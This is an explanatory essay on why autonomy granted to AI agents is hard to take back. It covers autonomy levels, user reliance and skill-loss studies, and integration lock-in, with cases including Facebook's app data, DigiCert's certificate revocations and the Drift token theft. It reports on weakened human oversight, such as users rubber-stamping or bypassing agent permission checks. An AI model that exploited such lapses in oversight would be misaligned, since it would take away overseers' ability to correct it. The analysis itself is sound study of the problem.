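# Why AI autonomy, once granted, is hard to withdraw

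## What does it mean to grant an AI system autonomy and to take it back?

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions such as running code, sending messages, editing records or moving money. Companies use agents to write programs, answer customers and process paperwork. Usually a person must approve the agent's actions at first, and the company relaxes this requirement as the agent proves useful. Restoring it is simple in principle but can be hard in practice, because the staff who did the work may have left, other programs may depend on the agent, and competitors may offer customers the autonomy that the company wants to remove.

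Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, counts any AI system with tools for taking actions. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition, under which the software must be able to make plans that fit the situation in an unpredictable environment. The broader definition suits a discussion of withdrawal because an organisation that withdraws autonomy from an agent takes back a power to act, however the software chooses its actions.

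*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to carry out intended actions, which depends on the tools the agent can use. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has dozens of tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has high agency and low autonomy.

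An autonomy increment is one added piece of freedom for an AI system, such as a new permission, a longer unsupervised run or the removal of an approval step. It can therefore raise either agency or autonomy, as Feng and colleagues define them. A recent example is a change to the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask the user to approve each action unless the user chose otherwise. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the new default, in which an automated check reviews actions, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones. The company announced the change in August 2026 and extended it to most of its Claude apps in October. In Anthropic's own tests, the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did, so an increment does not always reduce safety.

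Withdrawal means taking an increment back, so that the system again needs approval or loses the access.

### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers have long graded automation by level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work and cites the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers now use. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which are based on the user's remaining role.

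The Knight First Amendment Institute's web edition of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* uses a single request to illustrate all five levels. A user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level and user's role | What happens to the request | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries, summaries and code along the way. | Everything. The agent takes no action that the user has not requested or approved. |
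| 2. Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and the two divide the tasks and work in parallel. | Change the agent's work directly, or take over a task at any time. |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge. | Comment, pause the agent and request changes. There may be no way to take over. |
| 4. Approver | The agent picks its own sources and data. It turns to the user for passwords, for sign-off and when it gets stuck. | Approve or reject at those points, and name in advance the actions that need approval. |
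| 5. Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. | Read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch that stops everything. |

The role names are easy to misread because an older scale by Morris and colleagues uses some of the same words for the AI. A "consultant" on that scale is an AI that a human calls on for advice, whereas Feng and colleagues use the word for a human whom the agent calls on. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, shows the two side by side.

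The model, tools and computer are the same in every row of the table. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before each step, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined task. If they are right, an organisation can reduce an agent's autonomy without switching to a weaker model.

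Usage data give this view some support. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it stops, and found that the longest stretches (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across the release of new models. If capability alone had driven it, each release should have produced a jump. But Anthropic also found that the designer doesn't fully determine how much autonomy an agent exercises in practice. In its account, this depends on the model and the user as well as the product. The model may stop to ask a question, and the user may approve everything or watch closely. So a company can restore an approval button and still get little supervision if its staff click without reading.

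A single product can also operate at several levels, so a statement about an agent's autonomy has to specify the task. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) applied the scale to 30 widely used agents and found that most operate across a range. In one chat product, an ordinary conversation is at level 1 and a "deep research" task is somewhere between levels 3 and 5. On HubSpot's platform for business agents, a person configures the agent at levels 1 to 3, and the finished agent then runs at level 5 whenever a change in the data triggers it.

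### What an organisation can withdraw

"Taking back autonomy" can refer to four different things, and each leaves something different in place.

An organisation can withdraw a single permission, such as write access to a payments system, but the agent may keep working unsupervised on whatever it can still reach.

It can withdraw a level of unsupervised action, so that the agent keeps its tools but a person must again approve what it does with them. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes the mechanism as a checkpoint, a pause at a fixed point in the work regardless of the quality of the agent's output. Adding a checkpoint moves that step towards level 4, and removing one moves it towards level 5.

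It can withdraw a particular model or vendor and put another in its place.

Or it can return the whole delegated task to people or to older software. This goes further than switching off a tool. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that delegation hands over authority and responsibility along with the work, so somebody has to be ready to take those back too.

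Removing a vendor may leave autonomy unchanged, even though it looks like the most drastic of these steps short of ending the task. Permissions, spending limits and approval rules often belong to the platform the agent runs on, not to the model. Staufer and colleagues found that 9 of their 30 agents let customers choose among model providers. A customer who switches provider can keep every rule that determines what the agent may do alone. The same can happen on a much larger scale. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department tested models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to take over Claude's classified work. Changing the model can even raise autonomy by accident. If the new model stops to ask questions much less often than the old one, the agent acts alone more of the time under the same settings.

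Many products also make it hard to carry out a step-down, which is a return to a lower level of autonomy at which the system still works. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 document some way to pause or stop, and four that run autonomously document none. On some business platforms, a manager who wants slightly less autonomy can only stop all agents or retract the deployment.

### Having the right to withdraw and being able to

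Formal revocability is having the right and the technical switch to withdraw an AI system's autonomy. Effective revocability is being able to withdraw it with losses and delays that the people in charge would accept. An organisation can have formal revocability without effective revocability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an organisation that keeps its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, but finds it harder and harder to intervene because it lacks a workable alternative. The paper is a conceptual analysis and does not measure how often this happens.

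The economists Aghion and Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever holds the information and takes the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI systems that advise managers. A system that draws up the list of options can acquire real authority while the manager still signs every decision.

Whether an organisation can effectively revoke an agent's autonomy depends largely on the withdrawal cost and the fallback. The withdrawal cost is everything the organisation loses or spends in stepping back, including rebuilding, retraining, rehiring, delay and lost customers. The fallback is the people, procedures or other systems that can do the work once the agent's autonomy is gone. A good fallback lowers the withdrawal cost, which is why Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent backup systems, retained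 human expertise and tested transition procedures. Withdrawal also has a social downside. Under *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and agents, a team should be able to reassign any delegated task to a human "without friction or stigma". The stated reason is that organisations under pressure to produce tend to delegate more and more.

Whether an agent's actions can be reversed is a separate question from whether its autonomy can be revoked. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, so a draft is easy to undo and a payment is hard to undo, whoever approved it. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface looked irreversible. That is reassuring about single mistakes, but it has little bearing on whether the companies using those agents could do without them, because a company can correct every error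 an agent makes and still have nobody left who knows how to do the job.

### The invoice agent

In an invented example, a company installs an AI agent in its accounts department to handle suppliers' invoices and gives it more autonomy in four steps. The agent saves the company $10,000 a month.

At first, the agent only drafts payments. It reads each invoice and fills in the payment form, then a clerk checks the details and sends the money. To undo this, the company removes the agent's access to the accounting system and deals with any waiting drafts. The clerk can go back to filling in the forms, having checked every invoice all along.

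Next, the agent pays invoices under $500 once the clerk clicks to approve them. This makes the clerk an approver (level 4) and gives the agent a new permission to move money. The company can withdraw that permission at the bank in minutes, but it must also find time for the clerk to enter small payments by hand again, and recover any that went to the wrong account. The clerk may also have stopped reading invoices before approving them, which is harder to notice.

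Next, the company lets the agent pay invoices under $5,000 without approval. This step combines two increments, since it raises the limit tenfold and removes the approval click. For these invoices the clerk is now close to an observer. The agent's rating on the scale of Mitchell and colleagues, which grades agents by how much of the program's flow the model controls, would not change, because the software works as before and only the human's part has shrunk. To step down, the company has to have a person check invoices before they are paid, and that person needs enough time and knowledge of suppliers to judge them. Restoring the earlier arrangement would only partly help, because invoices between $500 and $5,000 went straight from manual handling to payment without approval. The company must either build a click stage for these invoices or return to paying them by hand, and invoices keep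 falling due while it makes the change.

Last, the agent deals directly with suppliers' systems. Their software sends invoices to the agent, which queries errors and agrees corrections without anyone opening an email. The company can still cut the connection in a moment, but the invoices then have nowhere to go, and the suppliers must change their software or reopen old channels before business can continue. Part of the burden of withdrawal now falls on other firms, which never agreed to prepare for it.

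The company's formal revocability is the same at all four steps because it owns the switch and the switch works. Its effective revocability shrinks because of changes around the agent, and replacing the agent's model would reverse none of them.

### Before launch, or on a date?

David Collingridge described this difficulty for technology in general in 1980, calling it the dilemma of control, and Croy (1996) sets out the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, change has become expensive and slow. In 1908, for example, the design of the car could easily have been changed, but nobody could foresee its effect on the air. By the time that effect was obvious, cars were everywhere. *Social Control of Technological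 Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, adds the political obstacle that groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it.

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it at little expense. Croy objects that a developer has to pay for monitoring and the means of correction, cannot spend the whole budget on them, and at the outset has no good way to judge how much is worth buying. The objection applies to the invoice agent, because keeping a clerk in practice for an emergency that may never come uses up part of the $10,000 a month. Croy's own answer is that developers are rarely completely ignorant, so they can often predict well enough to decide where the expense is worthwhile.

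One seemingly easy solution is to give the permission an expiry date. A sunset clause ends a permission on a set day unless someone renews it, so the company would have to decide each year whether the agent may keep paying invoices alone. Feng and colleagues propose a variant without a set date, in which an outside body would certify an agent for a maximum level of autonomy and the certificate would lapse when the agent's tools or surroundings changed. Both rules force a decision, but neither ensures that the company still has a clerk who knows the suppliers or a way to receive invoices without the agent. Is an expiry date enough to keep withdrawal possible, or must the company arrange for both before the agent makes its first payment?

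## How do users come to depend on an agent they used to supervise?

At the first step of the invoice example, the clerk could still easily take the work back. Companies tend to lose this fallback gradually. Users notice that they approve almost everything, so they switch the approvals off. They start giving the agent work they could not do themselves. Their old skills may fade without practice, and managers set deadlines and staff numbers to match the faster pace. The end state is workflow lock-in, in which staffing, skills, deadlines and tools all depend on the agent, and working without it is slow or impossible.

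Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who adopted agents first. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of agent actions through Anthropic's public interface, according to *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's article on the company's February 2026 study of agent autonomy.

### Approvals become routine

In that study, Anthropic compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic describes the increase as gradual and interprets it as a sign of growing trust, but notes that part of it may come from users changing the default settings because they prefer independence. Selection may also contribute, since people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach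 750 sessions.

Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users did, in about 9% of work steps against 5%, which suggests that they had not simply stopped supervising. Anthropic's explanation is that a new user who approves each action in advance has little reason to interrupt, whereas an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users have changed how they supervise. Someone who can spot a mistake in the middle of a task probably still understands the work well enough to take it back from the agent.

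This reassurance has limits, because experienced users still let more than 90% of work steps proceed uninterrupted, and many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. Anthropic found that 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. An interruption can also come too late to stop a harmful action, and it requires someone to be watching. Anthropic reports that Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight and has people review the finished code in the morning.

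By the time users give up approving actions, their approvals may provide little protection. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. To find out how closely people read them, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and swap one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used these figures to justify making automatic review the default. The testers may also have been less careful than they would be at work, because they had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline within a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

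If a company brings back permission prompts, its staff may click through them or switch them off again. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. Requiring approval of whole plans looks more promising, because people seem to exercise judgement when they review a plan. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

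### Work that users could not do alone

An agent also changes which tasks people attempt. Some programmers told METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, that they now choose tasks that suit the agent's strengths. Anthropic examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 for early signs of whether people with no formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. It puts average use at 20 hours per user per week, about half a normal working week.

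Some users have never done the work without AI. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten frequent users of AI chatbots in South Korea to go without them for four working days, record each moment they wanted one, and then give an interview. One participant, an engineering student, had never completed a coding task without ChatGPT, doubted it was possible, and felt little will to learn because ChatGPT helped so well. Another, a junior developer, admitted to being "a developer who can't even catch a bug" after a long habit of copying code back and forth without fully understanding it.

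Withdrawal is harder for a team that took on a project only because an agent could write the code. The clerk might need only a few weeks of practice to refresh an old skill, but the team has no earlier method to return to. If it loses the agent, it has to hire someone who can do the work, train its members from the beginning, or abandon the project.

### Does unaided skill fade?

The best-known evidence that people lose skills they already had comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without this software at four Polish centres before and after the centres began to use it routinely. In the three months before, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found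 one in 22.4% of 648, a fall of about a fifth. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning that reports these results, found no other study with direct evidence on whether doctors lose skills this way. It cautions that the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the mix of patients or a seasonal pattern could account for some of the drop.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards. For the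 seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

The two results are closer than they look. Both teams report an odds ratio, here the odds of finding a growth after exposure to AI divided by the odds before, so a figure below 1 means a decline. The Polish estimate is 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), and the estimate for the experienced Norwegian doctors is 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). A moderate decline, with an odds ratio of around 0.8, would fit both. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The result for the less experienced doctors is fragile because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase.

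*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers learn a new skill when AI helps them with the work. In the experiment, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group that coded by hand. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a person most needs to supervise an agent's code. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some members spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

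How people used the assistant seemed to affect their scores a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Average scores ranged from 24% to 39% in the three patterns where people left the coding or debugging to the AI, and from 65% to 86% in the three where they used it to understand the code. Four participants had the AI write everything and pasted in the result, finishing in 19.5 minutes on average and scoring 39%. Two others did nearly the same but then asked follow-up questions about the code. They took 24 minutes and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may already have been more eager to learn.

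The quiz came straight after the task, so the experiment can't show whether the gap lasts. It also tested a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents, which need fewer questions from the user and so prompt less thought. In their first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers had to move to a platform that allowed screen recording.

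Other recent work fits the view that the effect depends on the user. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, but this may be because weaker solvers asked more often. People also asked more often when help cost them less. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracks 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite contests.

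None of this establishes that whole professions are losing their skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the question is still open. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale, while AI companies' usage data cover millions of people but do not record what those people can do alone. Similarly, a company can see from its records that output has risen, but it would have to test its employees to find out whether any of them could still produce that output without AI.

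### A faster pace becomes the standard

People can also become dependent without losing any skill, because they get used to working at a new speed. METR came across this when it tried to repeat an experiment on programmers' productivity. In the original study, from February to June 2025, AI tools made tasks take 19% longer. In August 2025 METR began again with newer tools and 57 experienced open-source programmers, ten of them from the first study. Each programmer listed the tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task, and the programmers recorded how long it took. The data cover more than 800 tasks.

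With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time among the returning programmers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more), so both results are consistent with no speedup. METR considers these estimates unreliable because so many people avoided working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. A larger share than before said they would not want to do half their work without it, which made recruitment harder. One programmer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Another avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, and a third compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

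Part of the reluctance may come from METR's decision to cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR acknowledges this but thinks the main reason is that programmers now expect AI to speed them up more. It also notes that the problem seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks. The missing tasks were probably those on which AI helps most, so the true speedup is likely to be larger than the estimates. The speedup was also hard to measure because some programmers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to record, and some produced work of different quality with and without AI.

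These programmers had a median of ten years' experience, and most of them could presumably have done the tasks by hand. Their reluctance may show only that the tool is valuable. It would still make it harder for an employer to withdraw the tool, because the employer would have to persuade them to work at a speed they no longer accept, or lose them.

Users may not realize how much AI has sped up their work. Participants in the Korean diary study often underestimated how long a task would take without it. An English instructor had to rearrange appointments or work overtime when searching for materials took much longer than expected. Colleagues' expectations had changed too. A graduate student said a professor told him to use a chatbot to get paperwork over with. In such a workplace, a person who gives up the tool while everyone else keeps using it falls behind.

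There is less evidence on how whole companies reset their staffing and deadlines, and much of it comes from vendors. Anthropic reports that Garner Health made automatic review the default for all 550 employees and standardised its software development process around it. Users at business customers that adopted the mode submit about 25% more code changes for review, though Anthropic does not say how much of the difference the mode caused. If managers treat the higher output as normal, the company depends on the agent even if every employee remains fully competent.

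Suppose a team completed 30 tasks a month by hand, completes 45 with an agent, and has promised its customers 45. If the company withdraws the agent's autonomy and the team returns to its old speed, it falls 15 tasks further behind each month, even though it has lost none of its skills. After six months the backlog is 90 tasks, or three months of unaided work. The company has to break its promises or hire more people. A company that cut staff when it adopted the agent has to hire even more, and some firms that made such cuts have later rehired.

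### What sudden loss of access shows

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023, and access returned on 28 April. Economists used the ban as an early natural experiment, comparing the public activity of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with that of programmers in neighbouring or similar countries. Kreitmeir and Raschky published a first analysis within weeks, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), and replaced it with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) later studied the whole ban and its aftermath.

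| Analysis | Programmers compared | Time covered after the ban began | Change in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | Over 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | Two business days, then the next three | Software releases fell by about 50% among users who listed an organisation, then recovered |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days | No significant change in overall output; experienced users closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests) |
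| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | Four weeks of ban and four weeks after it | Output fell by 6.4% during the ban, then returned to normal |

A user in the sample had about a 2.4% chance of making a release, meaning a finished version that other people can install, on any given day. The ban reduced that by 1.2 percentage points, so the 50% figure describes a small absolute change. Broader measures of output showed no significant change. In the larger 2024 analysis, less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two business days of the ban, perhaps because ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing them down.

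The longer study best shows how long the disruption lasted. Compared with the week before the ban, output was down 7.9% in the first week, 2.9% in the second, 0.7% in the third and 7.4% in the fourth. The middle two figures are too small to distinguish from zero, and the last is only marginally significant. Programmers may have begun to adapt and then struggled again, or the weekly figures may be noisy. Either way, the figures do not show a steady recovery before the ban ended. Bonabi and colleagues also found that Italian programmers took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, though this result too is only marginally significant. It suggests that ChatGPT had been helping people start work they would otherwise have put off.

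Italy's ban on ChatGPT is now mainly of historical interest. ChatGPT was four months old and answered questions instead of carrying out long tasks, and probably few companies had reorganised their work around it. Italians could still reach it through software that disguised their location, and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working. A similar ban today would interrupt agents that people use for half the working week.

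The Korean diary study is more recent, and its participants were heavy users. Four days without the chatbot were not long enough for them to adjust. Some dropped tasks or postponed them until the study ended, and others accepted lower quality, such as unpolished English in a message to a professor. Participants also understood their work better, felt it was more their own, and sometimes found that colleagues gave better help than the chatbot. But there were only ten of them, most were students, and they knew exactly when access would return. The student who had never coded without ChatGPT would not have joined if a coding assignment had fallen in those four days. METR lost data for a similar reason. Both studies therefore probably understate dependence, because the people who would suffer most without AI tend not to take part.

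Outages are usually too short to force anyone to find another way of working. Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) records a 78-minute outage on 28 April 2026 that affected the chatbot, the API and logins to Claude Code. Users could simply wait for it to end. But Xu, Velez and colleagues (2026) suggest in *When ChatGPT Is Down, So Are Our Brains* that even brief failures can impair people's thinking and judgement beyond the immediate loss of help, and they recommend that organisations prepare fallback routines.

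*AIDA* (2026), the largest collection of outage data, lists 5,868 incidents at 30 AI providers and matches them with records of automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain and on Base, a network built on top of it. The number of active addresses doing arbitrage (profiting from price differences between markets) had quadrupled in under two years as AI made trading software cheaper to write. During outages, the release of new trading code stalled but existing bots kept trading, because the traders depended on AI to build and change their software but not to run it. In a business whose software calls an AI agent at every step, an outage would disrupt the running software too.

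## Why are permissions hard to revoke once other software relies on them?

An integration is software, or a business process, that relies on an AI system's permissions or interface, such as the suppliers' billing software in the last step of the invoice example. A program usually fails when it loses access to another program, whereas the participants in the Korean diary study could postpone an assignment or ask a colleague when they lost ChatGPT.

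### How others come to build on a permission

Many online services handle permissions through a standard called OAuth. Suppose the company wants its invoice agent to read bills in an online accounting service. The agent's maker sends an administrator to the service's consent page, which lists what the agent will be able to do. If the administrator approves, the service issues a token, a string of characters that represents this permission. The agent includes the token with each request, and the service checks that it is still valid and covers the action. The agent never learns the administrator's password, and the administrator can cancel the token without closing the account. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, cite OAuth as evidence that people can delegate access in small, revocable pieces.

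Cancelling an agent's access token is technically easy, because the service only has to stop accepting it, but doing so can break what other people have built on that access. For example, a dashboard may display the agent's payment records, and the finance team may base its cash forecast on the dashboard. The administrator who approved the token may not know that either exists.

Written promises about an interface do little to limit what other software relies on. Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, observed that once an interface has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever the contract promised. Programmers call this Hyrum's law. Nordic APIs' *What Does Hyrum's Law Mean for API Design?* explains that developers build on what an interface does in practice, including behaviour its owner never documented.

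Other software can come to rely on an agent's speed. Suppose the invoice agent has always confirmed invoices within a minute, and the suppliers' software gives a 2% discount on any invoice confirmed within ten minutes. The company then restores human approval, and a clerk works through the queue twice a day. The message format and the suppliers' access stay the same, but almost every discount lapses. On $400,000 of invoices a month, that costs the company about $8,000, nearly as much as the $10,000 the agent saves. Nobody had promised the suppliers a reply within a minute, and the person who decides to restore approval may never have heard of the discount.

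### Facebook and friends' data

From April 2010, a Facebook user who installed an app could also give its developer data about the user's friends. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) lists 30 kinds of such data, including birthdays, photos, and religious and political views. Facebook did not ask the friends, who could stop the sharing only by finding a setting on a page separate from the main privacy settings. The complaint, which accused Facebook of violating a 2012 Federal Trade Commission privacy order, presents the government's side, though it quotes Facebook's internal documents at length.

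Facebook could end apps' access to data about users' friends at any time, and by August 2013 it had decided to. An audit the next month found that one app had made more than 450 million requests for data in 30 days, about 33 times its number of monthly users. By 2014, more than 13,000 apps were requesting friends' data every day.

Facebook announced a stricter interface for apps on 30 April 2014. New apps had to use it immediately, while existing apps had a year to switch. This kept the number of apps relying on the old one from growing while developers rebuilt theirs. Apps that wanted extra kinds of data also had to pass a review, and Facebook rejected more than half of them, according to its *Questions for the Record* (2018), a set of written answers to a US senator.

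The general cut-off took effect on schedule on 30 April 2015, about 20 months after the decision. However, Facebook told the senator that it had given fewer than 100 companies extensions of under six months, and one company until January 2016. SC Magazine reports that 61 developers received extensions. The longest went to Serotek, an accessibility app that users might have found hard to replace. Facebook also acknowledged that fewer than ten companies could in theory have reached some friends' data through access granted for a test, though it knew of none that had done so.

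The Justice Department alleges that Facebook privately let more than two dozen developers, including makers of games and dating apps, keep access to the old interface, some of them for years. A few held test access that Facebook left active until June 2018, nearly five years after deciding to end the practice. The complaint also alleges that money influenced who kept access. In 2013 Facebook considered cutting off apps that spent less than $250,000 on mobile advertising, while asking bigger spenders to confirm that they needed the data.

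The transition year spared developers a sudden loss, but it left users' friends exposed to further data collection. Facebook told the public in 2014 that everyone would now have to choose to share their own data. According to the complaint, it did not tell users that existing apps could keep collecting friends' data for another year. Ending access also could not recover the data developers had already taken. When Facebook investigated possible misuse in 2018, it could not establish where most of the data had gone.

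### DigiCert's 24 hours

A website's certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the real site. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the site's address. If an authority revokes a certificate, visitors may see a security warning and other software may refuse to connect.

In July 2024 DigiCert, one of the largest certificate authorities, found a flaw that had been in its checks since 2019. One method required an underscore before a random code, and DigiCert's system had sometimes left the underscore out. Industry rules gave the company 24 hours to revoke every affected certificate, and DigiCert (2024) told customers that it could allow "no extensions or delays". It had to revoke 83,267 certificates. The company's first incident report (Rowley, *DigiCert*) gives the number of affected customers as 6,807. They included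 hospitals' suppliers, telecommunications networks and cloud services.

Revoking the certificates took nearly five days, and Rowley (2024) gives the sequence of events in *DigiCert*, a second report on the delay. DigiCert notified customers on the evening of 29 July, but some missed the email and others took it for a scam. The next day a court in Utah ordered DigiCert not to revoke the certificates of one customer, Alegeus Technologies. Within an hour DigiCert had postponed the deadline for everyone to 3 August. The order was probably not the only reason, because DigiCert had already spent much of that day discussing the danger to critical infrastructure with browser makers and customers.

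Alegeus, which runs payment systems for health benefits, had only 72 of the affected certificates, according to Palmer (2025) in *Mitigations needed for legal action imposing delayed revocation*, but it could not replace them by itself. In its court filing, quoted in *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024), Alegeus said that hundreds of its clients had to take part and that its contracts generally promised them much more than 24 hours' notice. The clients in turn served people who used the accounts to pay for healthcare. CA/B Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a presentation to the industry body that writes the certificate rules, summarises the company's argument that millions of consumers would suffer, that a week's delay would do little harm, and that DigiCert had caused the problem.

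DigiCert's published customer terms allowed it to revoke a certificate without notice whenever industry standards required it. But Alegeus had signed client contracts that made sense only if certificates lasted until their expiry date, as they usually do. Customers also had reason to doubt that certificate authorities would enforce the 24-hour rule. A representative of Google's Chrome browser, commenting on Rowley's second report, recalled earlier warnings that late revocation was becoming routine. This resembles Hyrum's law, except that customers had come to depend on how the authorities enforced their rules rather than on how software behaved.

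People also disagreed about how much danger the delay posed. DigiCert called the chance that a code would match a real address "practically negligible". A participant in the discussion of Rowley's first report replied that DigiCert had misunderstood the purpose of the underscore. Some services let the public create addresses under a shared domain but block those that start with an underscore, so that nobody can use one to get a certificate for the whole domain. Without the underscore, an attacker might have been able to get such a certificate. However, a reader of the article on the lawsuit pointed out that Alegeus had plainly requested its own certificates, so keeping them for a few more days might have endangered nobody.

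DigiCert had planned to refuse all delays, so it had no system for judging who deserved one. Once it made an exception for one customer, many others asked for the same. On 1 August the requests overwhelmed its staff, and it stopped sorting them and gave every customer that had not yet replaced its certificates until 3 August. heise's *DigiCert*, a German news report, describes a large telecommunications company that ordered extra weekend shifts to replace several thousand certificates. Alegeus and DigiCert settled, and DigiCert revoked the Alegeus certificates along with the rest.

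DigiCert blamed the delay mainly on customers who still replaced certificates by hand. But even most customers with automatic renewal could not meet the deadline, because their software handled routine renewals but did not check for notices to renew early. A company with a backup for its AI agent could also be unprepared for an emergency if it tests the backup only during planned maintenance.

Palmer worried that other unprepared customers would copy Alegeus. One remedy Palmer suggested was to make the revocation deadline so short that no customer could reach a court first. The other was for browsers to automatically stop trusting any authority that missed a deadline. Others on the mailing list objected that a court might order an authority to reverse a revocation, and that it would be unethical to make staff choose between obeying a judge and saving their company. A commenter on Rowley's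 report thought DigiCert should have revoked first and told customers afterwards. That would have prevented the lawsuit, but it would have left Alegeus's clients and their customers unprepared for the failure.

### The Drift tokens

Drift is a chat agent, owned by the sales software firm Salesloft, that companies put on their websites. It held access tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep their client records, so that it could pass on what it learned from visitors. Attackers stole these tokens and used them between 8 and 18 August 2025 to copy data from the accounts. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations.

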